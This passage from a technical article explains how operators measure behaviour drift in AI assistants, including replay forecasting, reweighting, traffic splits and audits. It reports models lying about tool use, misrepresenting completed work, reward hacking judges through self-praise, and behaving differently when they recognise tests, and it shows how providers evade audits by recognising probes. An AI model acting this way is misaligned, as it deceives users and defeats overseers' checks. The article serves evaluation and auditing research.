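The choice of which month's requests to use can sometimes reverse the conclusion. Suppose the new assistant refused 10% of simple requests and 5% of hard ones, for an overall refusal rate of 7.5% in April. Measured on April's requests, the change in behavior lowered the rate by 3.5 percentage points. Measured on March's, it raised the rate by 3.4 points. Both results are correct, because the new assistant serves April's customers better than the old one would have, but it would have served March's customers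 worse.

Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, looked for such reversals in hospital data. They compared the death rates of men and women in 139 overlapping groups of intensive care patients and estimated how much of the gap was explained by differences in the patients' condition at admission. With linear regression, at least one component changed sign in 27 groups, but only two of these reversals were statistically significant at the 5% level. With the most complex model, there were reversals in 76 groups, 19 of them significant. They recommend always reporting both directions and warn that averaging two components with opposite signs hides the disagreement.

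They see no reference as correct in general, but the shop's operator has to decide whether to go back to the old assistant. That decision would affect future customers, whose requests will probably resemble April's more than March's, so the first row of the table is the relevant one. It implies that going back would raise refusals from 8.5% to about 11%.

The decomposition also depends on how requests are categorized. Suppose hard requests include warranty disputes and legal questions. The assistant refuses 10% of the warranty disputes and 40% of the legal questions. If a third of hard requests are legal questions, it refuses 20% of hard requests. If the legal share grows to half, it refuses 25%, and the decomposition counts the 5-point increase as a change in behavior, though neither refusal rate has changed. The operator should also classify requests by what the customer wrote, not by how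 the conversation went. If "hard" means that the conversation ran long, a more talkative assistant will make requests look harder.

### How much real workloads move

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, compared English WildChat prompts from April 2023 to May 2024 using MAUVE, the cluster-based measure that is 1 for identical distributions. MAUVE averaged 0.54 between earlier prompts and those from a later month, compared with 0.96 between random samples, and it fell as the gap in time grew. Between regions, such as California and Tokyo, it averaged 0.05. In the 30 pairs of earlier and later prompts that they read, the later ones tended to be longer and to contain more formatting instructions.

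A change in what users ask can affect measured behavior as much as a new model does. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tracked how often ChatGPT misbehaved, such as by lying about its use of tools. For the median kind of misbehavior, the rate varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. For the kinds that changed most, the new model made the larger difference. OpenAI also changed system prompts while each model was in use, so users did not cause all of the variation within those periods.

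### Why a fixed probe set goes stale

Sending both assistants the same probe set keeps W fixed, so the operator needs an assumption only to extend the result to customers, namely that the probes resemble what customers ask. (Someone who wants a favorable result can also choose the probes to get one.)

That assumption becomes less reliable over time. A probe set written before the shop sold coffee machines has no questions about them, so the assistant could give dangerous advice on descaling them without affecting the score.

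Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested how well prompts that were two to three years old could predict rates of misbehavior in actual use. They gave about 100,000 WildChat conversations to five recent OpenAI models and compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehavior with those in actual use. The actual rates spanned four orders of magnitude, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. They also ranked the five models on each kind of misbehavior, and the rankings from the old prompts had an average correlation of 0.57 with the rankings from actual use.

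The old prompts worked surprisingly well for ordinary conversation but badly for newer uses. For six kinds of misbehavior in agent work, such as the model misrepresenting the work it had completed, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations contained at most two user messages, so they rarely resembled long tasks with tools.

The operator therefore has to add new probes, but replacing the whole set at once would change W again, and that alone could move the score. It is safer to add some each month, also send them to the old assistant while it is still available, and report the original probes separately.

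### Replaying recent conversations

The operator can take last week's requests from the logs and send them to both versions instead of writing probes. The requests then reflect current use and are the same for both versions.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying information removed, to forecast how often a model would misbehave after release. They picked a user's message at random, deleted everything after it, and had the candidate model write the next answer. An LLM judge then checked that answer for 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the share of bad answers served as the forecast.

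OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. In 13 cases, the true rate changed by at least half and another forecast was available for comparison. Replay predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them, while a test made from prompts that had caused trouble before did so in 7. For GPT-5.4, replay was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though it did better on 8 of the 11 rates that changed substantially.

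Replay also makes tests harder for a model to recognize. A model may behave differently when it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify which conversations were tests, it flagged 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of conversations from ordinary test collections.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, and the true rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. This splits the error in two, much as Kitagawa split a difference in rates:

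forecast / true rate = (replay on old requests / replay on new requests) × (replay on new requests / true rate)

The first ratio measures the effect of the changed workload, and the second measures the effect of flaws in the replay, such as tools that work differently from the real ones. Most of the largest errors came from flaws in the replay. Without those flaws, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. That is reassuring for successive models in one product, though a shop would still notice 2.5 times as many complaints. An operator can check for replay flaws before an update by replaying the old assistant on its own logs. If its new answers differ from the logged ones by more than the noise floor, the replay is faulty.

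Tool calls are difficult to replay because the data behind them changes and some calls have real effects. An order that was in the warehouse last week has arrived by now, and repeating a refund call could issue a second refund. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools for 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI's own staff. When this model had only limited information, a judge that had to pick the real session from a pair chose the imitation 11.6% of the time. When the model had the original session, the code as it stood then, past tool responses and read-only access to other services, the judge chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing. They used these sessions to forecast the behavior of GPT-5.5, which was more often misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

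The logs contain only requests that people have already sent. If the new assistant accepts photographs, customers will start sending pictures of broken kettles, and no old conversation will contain one. The logs may also be incomplete. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed this use of their data, so their forecasts describe the remaining users best.

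### When users respond to the assistant

In a conversation, later requests depend partly on the assistant. Let U be the probability of a customer's next message, given the conversation so far. The probability of a whole conversation is then

W(x₁) × P(y₁|x₁) × U(x₂|x₁, y₁) × P(y₂|x₁, y₁, x₂) × …

A new assistant gives different answers, which change what customers write next. Suppose the old assistant always asks for the order number in its first reply and the new one doesn't. If the operator replays an old conversation from the customer's second message, that message already contains the number, so the new assistant appears to do well. Replaying from the first message would show that the new assistant doesn't ask for the number, but not how many customers would give up.

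Williams and colleagues regenerate only one answer per conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts. But they were counting misbehavior in single answers. An operator may want to know whether customers get their refunds, which depends much more on the whole conversation.

A randomized traffic split deals with this problem by assigning each customer at random to the old or the new assistant over the same few weeks. Both groups start with the same workload on average, including any new kinds of request, and each customer responds to the assistant they have. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 11% and 8.5% at the 0.05 level, the operator needs about 2,200 conversations with each assistant. The operator also has to keep the old version running during the test. Some customers will get the worse assistant, so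 replay is a better first step if the update might be harmful.

Randomly assigning users to the old or new assistant makes only their first messages comparable. Suppose each group has 80 simple conversations and 20 hard ones. Every conversation with the old assistant takes four messages, while the new assistant finishes the simple ones in one. Both assistants refuse 2% of simple messages and 20% of hard ones.

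| | Messages | Refusals | Refusals per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old assistant | 320 simple, 80 hard | 22.4 | 5.6% |
| New assistant | 80 simple, 80 hard | 17.6 | 11.0% |

The new assistant is quicker and refuses fewer times in total, but its refusal rate per message has almost doubled because there are fewer messages. The operator should therefore compare results per conversation, or per customer if customers often return. The count must include everyone assigned to each assistant, because leaving out annoyed customers who quit would make the assistant that annoyed them look better.

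### Reweighting the old logs

An operator who no longer has the old assistant can reweight its logged answers to match the new workload. Each old answer gets the weight

new share of its request / old share of its request

In the example, simple requests get a weight of 0.5 / 0.8, or 0.625, and hard ones get 0.5 / 0.2, or 2.5. The old assistant's weighted refusal rate is 11%, the same as in the decomposition. Weighting makes this estimate less precise because the few answers to hard requests now count for a lot. With these weights, 1,000 old answers give about as much precision as 640 unweighted ones.

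Reweighting can also work without categories. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (Lee, Cha and Kim, 2024) describes how to estimate the weights and then apply a classifier test or the MMD to the weighted data. The weights can come from a classifier trained to tell old requests from new ones. If it trains on equal numbers of both and gives an old request a probability p of being new, that request's weight is p / (1 − p). An old request rated 99% likely to be new gets a weight of 99, so its answer can dominate the result.

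A kind of request that never appears in the old logs would have an infinite weight. Suppose 10% of April's requests concern coffee machines, which the shop didn't sell in March. The old assistant might have refused all of these requests or none of them, so its total refusal rate on April's requests is uncertain by 10 percentage points, no matter how many old answers the operator has. The operator can compare the assistants on the other 90% and should report the coffee machine requests separately.

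Later messages in a conversation have the same problem, because their context includes the assistant's earlier answers, and the old logs contain none of the new assistant's answers. The operator can avoid this by basing the weights on only the customer's first message and then scoring the whole conversation that follows.

### Testing the answers given the requests

A weighted rate describes only one behavior. To test for any change in P, the operator needs a conditional two-sample test, whose null hypothesis is that both systems answer each request the same way, even if the mix of requests differs. Zhu and Zhao (2026) point out in *Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions* that an ordinary two-sample test on pairs of requests and answers may reject solely because the requests have changed. This is true whichever distance the test uses.

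With a few categories, the operator can run an ordinary test within each one. But Lee, Cha and Kim prove that when requests vary continuously, as embedded texts do, a test that keeps its false positive rate at 5% for every possible unchanged system has at most 5% power against any change. No request then occurs twice, so any difference between an old answer and a new one could come from the small difference between their requests, if the system were sensitive enough to it.

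Practical tests therefore have to make assumptions, for example that similar requests get similar answers. One approach predicts two things from each request: the probability p that it comes from the new period, and the average score of its answer in both periods combined. For every logged answer, the operator then computes

(1 if the answer is new, otherwise 0, minus p) × (score − predicted score)

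For requests of one kind, the average of this product is p(1 − p) × (new rate − old rate). In the shop's example, with equal numbers of answers from March and April, p is 0.71 for hard requests and the average is about −0.008. For simple requests, the average is about −0.002. If the assistant had not changed, both averages would be zero, however much the mix of requests changed.

Zhu and Zhao extend this idea to the whole distribution of answers, using a method that learns to turn random noise into samples. They tested it on simulated data and data from a clinical trial. An operator could apply it to embedded answers, but it would miss differences that the embeddings don't capture.

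Such tests also assume that both sets of logs cover the same kinds of request. Hu and Lei's *A Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Test Using Conformal Prediction and Weighted Rank Sum* (2020) likewise uses weights to allow for different mixes of requests. If the old assistant is still available, replaying the requests is usually better, because comparing paired answers to the same request removes the need for most of these assumptions.

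### Two sets of faults at Anthropic

The opposite error is to mistake a real change in the system for ordinary variation among users. Anthropic has published accounts of two periods in which this error delayed the discovery of faults. The dates and details for 2025 come from InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) and Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

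| Fault | What it affected | When |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | A small share of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, up to 16% in the worst hour | August 5 to September 4, 2025 |
| Wrongly configured servers corrupted the output | Some requests to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2, 2025 |
| A compiler bug disturbed the choice of tokens | Some requests to Haiku 3.5 | Almost two weeks from late August 2025 |
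| Claude Code reasoned less by default | Users who kept the default setting | March 4 to April 7, 2026 |
| Claude Code kept deleting earlier reasoning | Sessions resumed after more than an hour | March 26 to April 10, 2026 |
| The system prompt limited the length of answers | Claude Code users | April 16 to 20, 2026 |

Both times, several faults overlapped and each affected a different part of the traffic. In 2025 the symptoms also differed between hardware platforms, and user reports did not point to one cause. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* adds that internal checks missed the problems at first and that it took many user reports to identify them. In 2026, Anthropic began investigating in early March but found the complaints hard to distinguish from "normal variation in user feedback". Neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of the product initially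 reproduced the faults.

Tests missed the two faults for different reasons. In 2025, the same request could get a good or a bad answer depending on which server handled it, so repeating a probe would eventually have reached a faulty server. If 16% of requests independently reach a faulty server, 20 tries have a 97% chance of including at least one such request. If only 1% do, the chance is 18%. The deletion of reasoning in 2026 depended on what the user had done before. It happened only after a session had been idle for an hour, so repeating a probe in fresh sessions could never trigger it. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to find, including a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week.

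Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning setting deliberately, to reduce long waits. In its tests, the lower setting had given slightly worse results on most tasks but much shorter delays. Users preferred the better results, and Anthropic restored the old default after about five weeks of complaints.

Anthropic had tested the length limit internally for several weeks without finding a problem. During the investigation, it removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't report that evaluation's noise floor or how many others it ran, so the figure alone is modest evidence that the limit did harm. Removing the limit was still reasonable, because it was easy to do and users were already complaining.

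Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to have more employees use exactly the version that customers get. It also promised a waiting period and a gradual rollout for changes that might reduce the model's intelligence. If Anthropic chooses the first users at random, a gradual rollout is also a traffic split, which would separate the effect of a change from that week's mix of requests. To catch a bug like the deleted reasoning, Anthropic would still have to compare resumed sessions separately, because the many unaffected sessions would dilute the difference in the average.

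## How can a drift score be gamed?

The errors described so far were unintentional, but someone can also deliberately make a drift score look good. The people measuring drift can choose conditions that produce the result they want. Training can raise a score without improving the behavior the score is meant to track. A provider, or the model itself, can handle test requests differently from ordinary ones.

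### Choosing the conditions

Suppose an update changed the assistant, but the AI company wants to reassure the shop that it didn't. The company has five reasonable ways to measure the change, each with an 80% chance of detecting it. If their errors are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one misses the change, and the company can report that one and leave out the rest. A rival who wants to show a change in an unchanged assistant can run five independent tests at the 5% level, with a 23% chance of at least one false alarm.

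In the refund example, the choice of prompts alone changed the distance from 0.015 to 0.15. A measurer can also game the baseline. If an unchanged assistant is rude in 2% of replies in some weeks and 4% in others, using a 4% week as the baseline hides a lasting rise to 4%. The threshold is the easiest to abuse, because someone who has already seen a distance of 0.08 can set it at 0.1.

Changing how texts are converted into numbers can reverse a result. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compared how much human and machine writing drifts over time. The human writing usually drifted more when sentence embeddings were used to measure meaning, but it drifted more in only 22% to 26% of matched comparisons when weighted word counts were used. A second sentence-embedding model agreed with the first, so checking one against the other would not have revealed the reversal. The choice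 of judge also matters. *The Wording Effect* (2026) measured how often rewording a question turned a right answer into a wrong one, and replacing the models that wrote, checked and graded the rewordings moved the average by up to 11.9 percentage points.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of model and prompt can distort a study's results. They had 18 language models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. By picking a model and one of a few prompt wordings, a researcher could have produced a false effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses where none existed, hidden 98.1% of the true effects, and reversed 68.3% of them. Honest researchers also get wrong results for about 31% of the hypotheses, even with the best models tested. An operator who compares an LLM judge's scores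 for two assistants is doing much the same kind of analysis.

The usual remedy is preregistration, which means publishing the plan before the data exist. This is difficult with language models because anyone can try a hundred prompts on an existing model before registering the one that worked. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah therefore propose registering the whole procedure and running it on the first suitable model released afterwards (*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, 2026). They tried 11 configurations on 20 models, using two tasks with no true effect. When a configuration produced a false effect on one model, it failed to produce one on the next model in 74% of cases for one task and 73% for the other.

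Those rates are less impressive given the second task's threshold, which was so low that random guessing would reach it 31% of the time. But tuning on one model gave almost no advantage on the next, which is favorable and matters more. A configuration that had "worked" on the old model worked on the new one 27% of the time, compared with about 24% for all valid combinations. A stricter threshold would fix most of the remaining problem.

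The median wait for a new model was about 10 days. The shop's operator can do something similar without extra delay by writing down the probe set, scorer, threshold and baseline before the AI company releases its update. The drawback is that an operator who later replaces a poor measure has to report both the planned result and the improved one.

### Ten small steps

A moving baseline can hide a large change without anyone intending it. Suppose the operator compares each release only with the previous one and accepts a distance of up to ε. If the distance obeys the triangle inequality, then after ten releases R₁ to R₁₀,

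D(R₀, R₁₀) ≤ D(R₀, R₁) + D(R₁, R₂) + … + D(R₉, R₁₀) ≤ 10ε

Total drift can reach its limit when every change goes in the same direction. If an assistant passes 20% of conversations to staff and each release adds 2 percentage points, it passes 40% after ten releases. Each release stayed within a 2-point tolerance, but the total change is ten times that. If the changes went up and down at random instead, the total would typically be about √10, or 3.2, times the tolerance.

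Some drift scores allow much more. The energy distance and the MMD, as defined earlier, are squares of distances that obey the triangle inequality. The squares themselves don't obey it, so ten steps that are each within tolerance can add up to 100 times the tolerance. KL doesn't obey it either. If each release shifts a bell curve of scores by the same small amount in the same direction, the KL from the original after ten releases is 100 times the KL after one.

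The remedy is to keep the original baseline as well as the latest one. With limits of 2 points per release and 5 points from the original, the operator in the example would stop at the third release. The operator has to keep the original answers and rescore them whenever the scorer changes. The operator can legitimately choose a new original, for example after deliberately making the assistant pass more conversations to staff, as long as they record that choice and the total change so far.

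### Training against the score

Suppose the shop asks for an update whose answers stay close to the old ones in embedding distance, and the AI company trains the model to keep that distance small. The new assistant may copy the old one's greetings, length and phrasing but give customers the wrong return period. Embedding distance is a reasonable sign of similar behavior only if nobody trains the model to reduce it.

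A judge's scores can also be gamed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that automatically rewrote the prompt of a defect-finding system. The judge favored explanations that used certain terms, so the program made the system begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports that the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision in identifying defects didn't change.

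Wahi points out that developers can exploit a judge's errors by retraining a model, rewriting its prompt, or just selecting among its answers. Suppose a company generates 16 answers to each question and sends the customer the one the judge rates highest. If 1% of answers contain a phrase the judge greatly overrates, about 15% of the selected ones will. Yet selecting from 16 answers can't raise the KL divergence from the original model above log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8 nats per answer. When the prompt is rewritten, the operator can at least read what changed, though even a short new instruction may have effects that are hard to foresee.

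*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studied this under controlled conditions. The researchers trained the small model Qwen3-4B on a judge's scores plus a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as praising its own answer. They also recorded the score without the bonus, so they could see when the two scores diverged. In six of eight settings, the model learned to earn the bonus while the score without it stalled or fell. The table gives results for models trained on health questions. HealthBench tests health answers, and Arena-Hard is a general test in which an LLM judge compares pairs of answers.

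| Training | HealthBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 10.3 |
| Judge without a bonus | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| Bonus for certain words | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| Bonus for blessing the user | 43.2 | 10.7 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 8.5 |

The first two bonuses prevented most of the improvement the model would otherwise have made on health questions, but its Arena-Hard scores barely reflect this. In a parallel experiment on following instructions, the self-praising model scored 23.7 on a test of that skill, compared with 33.3 after training without a bonus, but it scored higher on Arena-Hard (10.5 against 8.5). The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge also scored its new habits favorably.

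The damage can also be confined to one kind of question. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with a judge deciding which answers to reward. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. After training with this judge, Llama 3.1 8B was tested on new questions and refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it could name before. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused questions right, which shows that it could still produce the answers.

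Overall accuracy and the overall refusal rate did not reveal this. Models trained with strict judges withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 questions, compared with 26.6 for models trained with the same number of random rejections. A majority vote of five judges didn't help either. Models trained on it still refused 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals, because the judges, though from different companies, were uncertain about the same answers. Several instruments protect the operator only if their errors differ, so a second judge is less useful than a short program that checks facts, a few hundred human labels, or a breakdown by kind of question.

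Developers can look for a judge's weak points before training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiply how often the starting model writes a certain kind of worthless answer by how often the judge accepts it. Suppose each training step uses 256 answers. If 2% of them are just a bracket and the judge accepts 60% of those, about 3.1 bracket answers per step earn a reward. If 0.5% are just the words "Thought process:" and the judge accepts 90% of those, about 1.2 per step earn a reward, so the model should learn to answer with a bracket first.

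The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of Lyu and colleagues' 36 main runs. The pattern with the highest product came first in all 12, while the pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. Lyu and colleagues had planted answers with these patterns in the model's earlier training because it almost never wrote them otherwise. The results therefore help predict which weakness a model will exploit during training, but not how often ordinary training goes wrong.

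### Correcting for style

If the weakness is a known preference for length or formatting, the operator can try to subtract it. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) does this for 137,113 votes from a French site where people compare chatbots' answers. It gives every model a rating so that

log odds that A wins = rating of A − rating of B + b × (difference in use of bold type)

and does the same for other kinds of formatting. An answer with one standard deviation more bold type had 19% higher odds of winning, which turns an even contest into a 54% chance. Correcting for formatting significantly changed the ratings of 87 of the 116 models, although the ratings before and after had a correlation of 0.985. The ranking as a whole was therefore sound, but a company could still have moved its own model by adding bold type.

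Length-controlled win rates remove the part of a judge's preference that a regression attributes to length. According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), this makes win rates harder to raise with long answers and brings them closer to rankings based on human votes.

Both corrections can remove too much, because some answers are longer for a good reason. When Soumik gave judges a complete answer and a truncated copy, they correctly chose the complete one 88% to 100% of the time. A length correction would remove part of that preference. The corrections also cover only the features included in the regression, so a company could still game the score by training its model to praise itself. An operator should report both the raw and the corrected results.

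### When only some requests get the advertised model

A provider might serve a cheaper model for only some requests. Cai, Shi and colleagues tested how well audits detect this in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). For each of two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, they mixed the model's answers with answers from its 8-bit copy, then applied Model Equality Testing, which compares texts using the MMD. When 20% of the answers came from the copy, the test flagged a difference roughly 5% of the time, about as often as it would for an unchanged model.

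The mathematics of the MMD explains the loss. If a share π of the answers comes from a substitute S, the average feature list moves from μ_P to (1 − π)μ_P + πμ_S, which is π times as far as a full replacement would move it. The MMD is the square of that distance, so

MMD with mixing = π² × MMD with full replacement

When the substitute gives 20% of the answers, only 4% of the distance remains, and the auditor needs about 25 times as many answers for the same power. Average scores are also harder to use. If the substitute scores 5 points lower on a benchmark, a 20% share lowers the average by only 1 point, which again takes about 25 times as many answers to detect.

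Comparing tool choices instead of words doesn't stop a provider from hiding a substitution by sending some requests to the genuine model. Wang and colleagues report that, with 1,000 requests, AgentProv still detected GPT-4o mini in place of GPT-4o when 40% of the requests went to GPT-4o, but not when half did. They argue that a provider who has to serve the genuine model that often saves much less money. That is true, but a customer who pays for GPT-4o still gets GPT-4o mini half the time.

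A provider can defeat a test with fixed, publicly known prompts by recognizing them and answering only those with the genuine model. Repeating the test doesn't help. Cai and colleagues count benchmarks and questions about the model's identity among the tests that fail this way. Log probabilities are the strongest evidence they found short of special hardware, partly because a single request can reveal a lot. If one request were enough to expose a substitute that serves 20% of traffic, 20 ordinary requests would have about a 99% chance of catching it. But a provider that recognizes the audit can return genuine log probabilities or withhold them altogether.

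Miao and colleagues' method for estimating how many requests a relay redirects has the same limitation, because it covers only the requests in the audit. They leave relays that recognize audit requests for later work.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently when tested, even if its provider hasn't instructed it to. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic calls the model's rates of evaluation awareness "significant, and not always verbalized". Anthropic also reports that Sonnet 5 is significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra.

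A drift score can show a false improvement if the new model recognizes some of the tests. Suppose the old and new models both misbehave in 10% of real conversations of some kind. If the new model recognizes half the tests and behaves well in those, it misbehaves in 5% of tests, and the comparison shows half as much misbehavior as before.

A model may recognize a test without mentioning it, so counting mentions doesn't reliably measure how often it recognizes one. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned the test in 16% of samples from the evaluation organization Apollo Research, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the newer model might be less aware of the tests, or its awareness might be less visible.

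The obvious remedy is to make prompts more realistic. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown signs of recognizing tests in about 13% of transcripts from one automated assessment, especially in strange scenarios, and that Anthropic took this as an urgent reason to make its scenarios more realistic. OpenAI's experiments showed that replaying real conversations works well for ordinary behavior, but this requires users' data, and real conversations contain few extreme situations, which are the hardest to make realistic. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic says it withheld the full results of tests that tempted Claude Haiku 4.5 to commit blackmail or murder because the model had often recognized the scenarios, and Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent real behavior.

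### Private probes and shared anchors

Keeping the probes private makes it harder for a provider to prepare for them. Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to imitate the tool choices of a larger one on 48 tasks. AgentProv could not tell the two models apart on those tasks (p = 1.00), but it could on 12 new ones (p = 0.013), so the imitation had not carried over. They recommend scoring a private subset of probes separately and replacing it regularly, because each use reveals the probes to the provider.

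New probes need new reference answers. In the relay test by Miao and colleagues, a full set cost just $0.06 to $0.96 for the four models they priced. The larger problem is that the operator can collect these answers only while the old system, or a trusted copy of it, is available.

Rotation also makes scores harder to compare over time, because a new probe set may be easier or harder than the last. Suppose the assistant gave the wrong return period on 2% of the spring probes and gives it on 4% of the autumn ones. The assistant may be worse, or the autumn questions may be harder. The operator can estimate how much each contributed by keeping some probes, called anchors, in both sets. If the error rate on 200 anchors rose from 2% to 3%, the best estimate is that the assistant became 1 point worse and that harder questions account for the other point.

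But 200 anchors are too few to establish that. If the assistant's correctness changed on 3% of them, the 95% interval for the 1-point rise extends about 2.4 points either way. Narrowing it to 1 point either way would take about 1,200 anchors, and the operator can't rotate any of those probes.

Anchors may also become known. If results on the anchors look stable while results on the fresh probes decline, either the fresh probes are harder or someone has prepared the system for the anchors. The operator can check by sending the fresh probes to the old assistant, if it still exists, which will also do worse on them if they are harder. The operator could instead replace the anchors gradually, so that each set shares some only with the one before. But a comparison across ten sets then adds up ten estimates, each with its own random error, and the total error is about 3.2 times as large as for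 one. A better approach is to keep one group of anchors permanently and use it rarely, perhaps twice a year, alongside others that rotate.

### Independent access

Some gaming is impossible if outsiders can check what is running. Cai and colleagues tested a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that can prove to a customer which software and weights it is using. With 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced a small Llama model's total output by about 3% and made users wait 16% longer for the first token. The main obstacle is getting providers to agree to it, publish enough about their software for outsiders to verify the proof, and run the model on suitable hardware. Customers then have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider.

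An auditor who can run the weights on its own computers doesn't need such a proof, but few companies will hand over the weights of their best models. The auditor also has to reproduce the provider's system prompt, tools and settings, or it will measure a different system from the one customers use. Neither a proof nor access to the weights prevents a model from recognizing a test, so the auditor still needs realistic prompts.
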